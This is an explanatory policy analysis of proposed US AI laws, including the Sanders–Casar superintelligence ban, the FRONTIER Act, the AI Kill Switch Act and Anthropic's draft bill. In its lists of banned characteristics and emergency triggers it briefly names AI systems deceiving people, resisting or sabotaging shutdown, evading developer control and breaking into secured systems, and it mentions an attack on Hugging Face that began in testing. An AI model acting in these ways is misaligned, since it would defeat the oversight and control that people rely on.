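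The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Its term for a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a "precursor characteristic", and it names six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company that used such a system only in its own offices would still break the law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the first characteristic. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe others, which complete the list:

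1. automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
2. getting into secured digital or physical systems without authorisation
3. continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down
4. helping someone to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
5. deceiving people
6. modifying its own functions.

The law firm Crowell & Moring mistakenly presents some of these as the definition of superintelligence, but this makes little practical difference because the bill would ban a system with any one of them.

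Sobel's draft punishes work that improves precursor skills, so a company could keep selling a model it had already finished. The American bill forbids people to possess a system with a listed characteristic, so on a plain reading, someone who had downloaded such a model to a home computer would break the law.

The pause on advanced development would apply to any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, regardless of its capabilities. Some leading models had passed that threshold by 2024.

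### What a developer would have to do

If Congress enacted the bill, a company that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would first have to wait for the Department of Artificial Intelligence to hire its staff and write its safety rules. Once the pause ended, the company would need a federal charter. It would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit its plans to the department before development began and obtain final approval before releasing the model to the public.

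The department would monitor the model at every stage. If it found a dangerous capability, such as subverting shutdown commands, it would supervise its removal. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. If the system were a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

Setting up the AI department and writing its rules could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it was formed by merging 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have no comparable agencies to absorb, and federal rules often take more than a year to write. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by not nominating a secretary, while one who wanted development to resume could appoint a secretary quickly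 and have the department write lax rules.

The heaviest penalty, 20 years in prison, would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside a company who recklessly broke the law, according to Tom's Guide. Executives and lone developers would therefore face more risk than ordinary engineers. A company could lose its charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. It would also have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

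### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early that month, included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains.

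The early wording would have covered models that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. By September, several commercial models could translate, write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions as well as a competent adult, so the ban would have applied to much of the industry, whatever the sponsors intended.

The later wording excludes a model that only matches people, or outperforms them in only a few fields, but it does not specify which people. Many adults write worse code and legal summaries than a commercial chatbot does, so a prosecutor who used the average adult as the benchmark could argue that some current models already exceed human performance in most domains. If the benchmark is the best expert in each field, the ban would apply only to far more capable systems. The result also depends on which domains are counted, since a list of mostly written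 tasks would favour the model more than one that included tasks such as raising a child.

The early wording seems to come from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy review large models. That bill also used the phrase "match or exceed", but it required the system to work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad goals and to have the potential to change itself in ways that could defeat human control. A chatbot that waits for instructions would not qualify. The 2025 bill could also use a loose definition because it did not ban superintelligence, but would have officials propose options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki.

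Dropping "match" narrowed the permanent ban but did not change the list of precursors, which has the greater effect on current models.

### Models already on sale

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw leading companies' current systems, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors. Their September release says that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's list of forbidden characteristics includes both abilities. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason says that whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

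The sponsors could answer that automating "the process" of research means doing all of it, not writing some of the code while people choose the experiments. A court might accept this reading, and it would give little weight to a press release. But the bill separately forbids acceleration, which does not require the AI to do everything. Reason also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Sobel's draft avoids this gap by requiring a person to approve each material stage.

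Casar has responded publicly that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", Scripps News reports. According to Roll Call, he also said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities gives his response some support, because a company might be able to keep selling a chatbot after removing its ability to hack. But developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the ability in place for anyone who gets past the refusal. This training might not be enough, because the bill concerns what a system can do.

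Casar also describes superintelligence more narrowly than the bill does. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called it "an AI superweapon" that is smarter than humans, impossible to control, able to defy commands to turn off and potentially capable of developing weapons of mass destruction. Few people would defend a company's right to build such a system. But his description combines all of these traits, whereas the bill would ban a system that met either half of its definition or had a single precursor.

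Reason's other complaint is that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts generally take recklessness to mean consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. An executive who trained a model to write better software, knowing it would probably also speed up AI research, might meet that standard without wanting to build a superintelligence.

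In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and proposed a "skinny bill" that would cover only that. The narrower bill would drop several of the disputed characteristics, but its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the present bill does not.

### The nuclear precedent

Sanders said that the penalties are modelled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, Scripps News reports. The main one is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids private people to make or possess an atomic weapon and requires a licence for a civilian reactor. Sanders and Casar's bill would likewise combine a ban with licensing. Its penalties are lighter than those for building an atomic weapon without authority, which since 2004 have ranged from 25 years to life in prison.

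The precedent shows that Congress can prohibit the private development of a technology, and that companies can still build an industry around its permitted uses. It also shows how a law can deal with dangerous knowledge and materials before anyone misuses them.

The Atomic Energy Act kept the bomb in the government's hands rather than banning it, and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, want nobody to have superintelligence, and their department would destroy any it found. Congress also had an easier job in 1946, because the government had paid for the Manhattan Project and no private company owned a bomb or expected to sell one. Today private companies own the leading models and have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in making better ones. Legislators can also define a weapon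 by its purpose, but a company could build a superintelligence for a purpose such as curing diseases.

The sponsors describe the proposed AI department's task as protecting the public, with no duty to promote the industry, but a later Congress could add one. Nuclear regulation is a relevant precedent. Congress originally told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Critics argued that one agency could not do both, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told that commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

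### Vagueness

Congress has a firmer legal basis for a development ban than the EU does. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covers marijuana grown at home for the grower's own use. Training a commercial model is much closer to commerce than growing marijuana for personal use. A company challenging the ban would therefore do better to argue that it violates constitutional rights than that Congress lacks the power to enact it.

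Its best argument would probably be vagueness. Under the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids and must not let police and prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was, and they kept reaching different answers.

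The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would also require a jury to guess which abilities might produce one, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. If the six listed characteristics are only examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh during a trial.

The government would have reasonable answers to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. Evaluators can test whether a particular model breaks into computers or resists shutdown. The Court also tolerates more imprecision in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means, but it is stricter when the penalty is prison. A judge could strike the phrase "could lead to" and leave the six characteristics in force.

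The compute threshold does not have this problem, because a company can count its operations. The broad definition of superintelligence is more vulnerable to it. The sponsors could reduce the risk by having the department publish pass-or-fail tests for systems and by punishing only developers who ignored the results.

### Computer code as speech

A developer could also argue that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Such arguments usually start from two court cases about encryption.

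In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before he published an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him, treating the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as speech and the licence as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding.

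Peter Junger, a law professor, sued over the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government may still regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The decision binds courts in four states, which do not include California, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

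The development ban would probably survive the *Junger* test. Training a model is mainly an industrial process, and preventing a catastrophe is an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions. A finished model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody reads to learn an idea, so it has a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program did. The ban would still let scientists publish papers on how to build a superintelligence, and a law that stopped them would be much harder to defend.

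The rule requiring approval before release looks more like the licence in Bernstein's case, especially for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a similar rule, under which a state board had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a court. Congress could set similar deadlines for the AI department, although evaluating a powerful model may take longer than assessing a film.

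### Compensation for lost property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Companies would complain about the money they had already spent on research, chips and data centres, since a ban would not take a model that no one had built.

Companies that sued for compensation would probably lose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer argued that the state had destroyed the value of his brewery by banning alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. Modern courts consider how severe the loss is, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Data centres have many other uses, which would limit the loss, and by September 2026 investors had heard the heads of the leading companies call for a slowdown, which gave them some reason to expect restrictions.

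A company would have a better claim to compensation if the department ordered it to surrender a model it had built legally before the Act. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of personal property, in that case raisins. The government could reply that it may destroy dangerous property without paying for it, citing *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards. That defence would be strong for a model that had attacked other companies, but weaker for one that only had a characteristic on the list.

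If the company won, the government would owe it money but the ban would stand. The Atomic Energy Act took this approach when it revoked patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons and promised their owners just compensation. A similar clause in the AI bill would remove one ground for litigation, at a possibly enormous cost to taxpayers.

### What Congress can leave to a new department

Congress cannot delegate its legislative power to an agency, so a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this rule leniently. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations under it in 1935 but has upheld many broad ones since, including, in 2025, one for a program that funds telephone and internet service. The Sanders–Casar bill gives its department a clear purpose and a list of dangerous capabilities, which would probably satisfy the rule.

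Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If the department decided that "human" meant the best expert in each field, a judge could therefore reject that reading. Congress could avoid this by expressly giving the department power to define the term, but opponents would then object that an appointed official was defining a crime.

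### Why existing agencies cannot impose a ban alone

If Congress refused to act, an existing agency might try to stop development under an old statute. It would run into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency taking a step of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. A broad or ambiguous phrase is not enough.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered a moratorium on evictions under a statute that let it make rules necessary to stop the spread of disease. The Supreme Court blocked the moratorium in 2021, reasoning that the statute listed measures such as fumigation and pest control and did not clearly grant power over the nation's rental housing. The following year, in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court explicitly applied the major questions doctrine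 and held that the agency could not rely on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to make power companies move away from coal.

A ban on frontier development would almost certainly be a major question, since it would stop one of the largest investment programmes in the economy. No existing statute clearly authorises one. Existing statutes let the Commerce Department control exports, the Federal Trade Commission police unfair and deceptive business practices, and the president obtain goods for national defence under the Defense Production Act. Congress did not write any of them to stop a company from training a model.

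The government has already stretched its older powers to regulate AI. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, wrote that the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, rested on "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI. It wanted Congress to legislate quickly to give companies a fair procedure. Export controls also restrict who may use a model rather than whether a company may build it.

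Much like a British regulator, an American one convinced of the danger could act within its own field, warn the public and ask the legislature for more power. The doctrine would not prevent Congress itself from banning superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department the clear authority that other agencies lack. Courts could still apply the doctrine if the department later tried to ban every commercial chatbot under a general power over "dangerous capabilities".

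### Who supports it and who does not

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who warned that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". The progressive pollster Data for Progress found that 68 per cent of likely voters backed the proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

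The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that each would stop or pause work if its models outpaced its safeguards. Those promises left each company to judge when that had happened. The bill goes considerably further than the promises because it would stop development without waiting for such a finding.

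The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants tighter control of advanced AI, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Amodei rejects a halt altogether.

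Republican leaders oppose binding rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, hoped that any guardrails would be "voluntary" and said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to understand it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The bill partly addresses this concern with an advisory board of scientists, so members of Congress would not judge the models themselves. Casar said of voluntary commitments that no other industry works that way. Trump refused limits because he would not "stifle growth", as he told the United Nations, according to Scripps News.

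Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, has announced a narrower plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, but only until the government had created safeguards. A new agency would place independent auditors inside every frontier company. The criminal penalties would apply to people who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, a higher standard of guilt than recklessness. If the final text keeps the condition about human input, companies could also keep using AI in research that people direct.

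Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, has proposed a framework that builds on the Sanders–Casar proposal, according to Crowell & Moring. It would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. Other Democrats with AI plans have asked for less. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal process for testing models, and Scott Wiener, a newly elected member of the House, wants safety standards that independent experts verify.

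### The votes in the next Congress

The bill has not left committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats will then control the committees and the timetable in both chambers, which Republicans control now.

A majority in each chamber is not enough to guarantee that the bill becomes law. Senators can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of them vote to end it. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

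| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republican votes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Republicans will have at most 176 House members and 44 senators, so overriding a veto would require about a sixth of those House members and a quarter of those senators to vote against their own president.

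Assuming that every Democrat would vote for a ban is optimistic. If a quarter of them, or 65, refused, the bill would have 194 Democratic votes in the House. It would then need 24 Republican votes to pass and 96 to override a veto.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, as a criminal ban would. A Democratic majority could instead vote to abolish the filibuster. The bill would then go to Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, and Democrats could not override his veto.

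Congressional leaders sometimes attach a disputed measure to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Most Republicans in both chambers defied him over funding for the armed forces, but they have not shown the same willingness to do so over AI.

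Some Republicans might support a narrower measure. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the 2025 risk evaluation bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. According to Reason, Casar told an interviewer in November that a narrow bill on recursive self-improvement could "maybe even" win Republican support. Four Republican senators and a united Democratic Party could send such a bill to the White House. Overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without them, supporters would need Trump to sign the bill or would have to wait for the next president.

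## The FRONTIER Act and other proposals to let government halt a model

Republican leaders oppose a ban on superintelligence, but Republicans have helped write several proposals that would let the government stop individual dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which has advanced furthest. The AI Kill Switch Act also has one sponsor from each party, and the Senate's Republican leader has been negotiating a third bill. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal. All four would let companies build and sell AI until an authority found a particular danger.

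### From the June draft to the November revision

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Neither the *Roundup* nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a power to halt a model, so the sponsors seem to have added one in the following weeks.

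The draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors therefore split it up and introduced the rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, which was the month of the larger draft. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only two days before the introduction, probably too late to affect the text much.

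By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a floor vote in December, but the Energy and Commerce Committee does not appear to have held the hearing.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. The revision would leave stricter state laws in force, whereas the July bill would displace them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). No published account mentions a change to the emergency order.

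Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would put at risk the Republican votes the bill would need in the Senate. Until the new text appears, the July version is the only complete one.

### How the government would learn of a danger

The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a company's size, according to the bill text on Trahan's website. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it. The developer would also have to notify the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model.

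A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it was following the framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verifier, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

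Verifiers would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. The test gives weight to innovation, and the company would supply much of the information about the benefits. A verifier who believed a model would soon cure major diseases could approve it despite a considerable risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Unlike the European Commission, the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Act would not cover such a model until Congress amended the law.

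### The emergency order

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

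An order could cover development and a company's internal use as well as release, so it could apply to models that the EU's power to withdraw products from the market does not cover. The Secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as one that let a company keep selling a model to hospitals but not to the general public, or one that forbade its release until a specified safeguard was in place.

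The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

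Within ten days of receiving a provisional order, the company could ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. After a final order, the company could go to the federal district court in Washington. Review there would favor the government, because the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Suing would not suspend the order. Before a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims.

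A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Three other designs

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

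The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage, much less harm than the FRONTIER Act requires. They also include some conduct that harms nobody, such as sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down. But incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when a model leaves the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle the point. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download and run, according to his office.

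Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. They do not seem to have published a text since.

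Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. It sets the same levels of harm as the FRONTIER Act but leaves the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in limiting the power. But it has also said more than most of its competitors about the danger, and its draft would still give the government a power to stop models that no statute now clearly provides.

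| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of catastrophe | Immediately, with a hearing afterwards | The Secretary at the hearing, in effect the company in court |
| Senate draft | The government, official not yet named | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not settled | Not settled, but the company would have to sue |
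| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | Immediately | The bill does not assign it, but the company must appeal |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | When the judge rules | The government |

### An audit ten days before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 11 March, and on 1 March its verifier concludes from tests that the model can evade shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce only if it also thought that the model would foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe and that the model's benefits did not outweigh the risk. If the model was also good at hacking, the verifier might well conclude both, and would have to tell the Secretary by 4 March.

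The Secretary would have a week. If the company agreed to postpone the release, no order would be necessary. If it refused, the Secretary could give it a few days to fix the model and then issue a provisional order on 9 March. The company could request a hearing by 19 March, and the Secretary would have to decide by 18 April. The provisional order would expire on 23 April. If a final order replaced it that day, the model would stay off the market until 22 July, more than four months after the planned release, unless the company satisfied the conditions for lifting the order sooner.

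The result could be different for a developer in the middle tier, which needs an annual auditor but not a verifier. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework but has no duty to refer anything to the Secretary. The company would have 30 days to send the audit report to the government. If it received the report on 1 March, it could wait until 31 March, nearly three weeks after the release. The Secretary could still act on information from another source, such as an employee, but the Act would not ensure that any arrived in time.

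The AI Kill Switch Act would not let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a delay, because the evidence came from structured testing. The government might sue instead. A company that could not reliably shut down its model might be breaching its duty to maintain that ability, and the Attorney General could go to court over an imminent violation. But it is unclear whether the duty would apply to a model that had not yet earned any money.

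After release, the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the company to turn the model off the first time it sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would still have to show a risk of catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act therefore sets a lower standard of harm, but it would not help until customers already had the model.

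Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report. Commerce Department lawyers would then have about a week to convince a judge. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours in other emergencies, but this judge would first have to understand the test results.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would not let the government act against a model likely to kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold. Safety advocates can also object that the government might act too late. A model acquires its abilities in training, perhaps months before anyone misuses them. If officials must wait until a catastrophe is close, thieves may already have copied the model, or its developer may have released it for download, and an order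 to the company would not recover the copies.

The FRONTIER Act's definition partly answers this. It requires only the risk, not the catastrophe, to be present or impending, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon next year might present that risk today. A court should follow a statutory definition over the everyday meaning of the word. But the Secretary's lawyers would probably worry that a judge would expect some sign of near-term harm, and they might advise waiting. The published descriptions of Anthropic's draft give no such definition, and under that draft the judge would decide the question from the start.

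The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap between its emergency power and its audits. Supporters of the high threshold could reasonably say that an emergency power should be for emergencies and that audits deal with slower dangers. But if a verifier recommends a correction, the text does not expressly require the company to make it. The company must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Regulations might require some corrections, but where they don't, a company could report honestly that it had rejected the advice, pay no penalty and continue until the danger became imminent.

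Congress could close the gap by letting the Secretary order a specific correction when a verifier finds a serious risk, and reserving full suspension for an imminent one. The EU's AI Act already lets officials act on risks that are not imminent, and Sobel's bill in Britain would too.

### The fear of arbitrary orders

The companies' fear of arbitrary orders has a recent basis. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of new export controls from the Commerce Department. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. Lau and colleagues report that policy experts warned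 that such improvised action could damage American leadership in AI. The department reserved the right to impose such controls again.

The FRONTIER Act would make this harder. Its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and an order issued any other way would be unenforceable. A company would therefore get written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date, none of which export controls guaranteed in June. But a president could still cite a different reason, such as foreign policy, and courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

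The weakest point is the first 45 days. The Secretary would issue the provisional order, choose the officer who conducted the hearing and make the final decision, and apart from constitutional claims no court could intervene. A 45-day suspension of a model that earns $10 billion a year would cost

$10 billion × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.2 billion

in sales, more than the property damage that counts as a catastrophe. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for its politics could do a lot of harm before a judge saw the evidence. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point, since a company could petition a federal appeals court as soon as it received an order.

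Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, gives companies the most protection but delays the response to an emergency. Police and prosecutors face a similar problem, and the law often lets them act at once and get a judge's approval soon afterwards. Congress could do the same, for example by letting the Secretary of Commerce stop a model for a week and requiring a court to approve anything longer. Neither bill does this, although it would address much of the companies' objection without delaying the first order.

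### Why halt powers fit an innovation mandate

Trump's June 2026 executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The Sanders–Casar bill would contradict that policy by requiring a charter and approval before release. A power to halt models is compatible with the order, since companies could still develop and release models without permission, and the government would need a reason to intervene.

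An emergency order would also do less economic harm than a ban and be easier to defend. It would stop one company's model for a limited time while its competitors carried on. A ban would stop every company from building a whole class of system, and an official told to promote growth would have to justify the loss of products that nobody has yet seen. Rep. Jay Obernolte has presented the FRONTIER Act in these terms, as a way to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to his office. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

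Supporters of stronger rules also accept the approach, at least as a start. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date. It wanted clearer auditing provisions and did not want federal law to displace state laws before the replacements were ready.

However, an official with a mandate to promote innovation can fulfill it by never halting a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department exists largely to promote American business. After a verifier's referral, the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every emergency order to Congress within three days, but would not have to publish or explain a decision to do nothing. State attorneys general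 could sign up to receive verifiers' referrals and might learn that the Secretary had not acted on one, but they could not halt the model themselves.

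## The White House and the states: voluntary commitments and state law

The Secretary of Commerce works for President Trump, who sees most AI regulation as a threat to American leadership. Trump has set out that view in four main documents since December 2025. None of them legally requires AI companies to do anything, and the first is meant to stop states from imposing their own requirements.

| Document | Whom it binds | Main content |
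|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies | Challenge "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some money from those states |
| Legislative framework, 20 March 2026 | Nobody | Asks Congress to override burdensome state laws |
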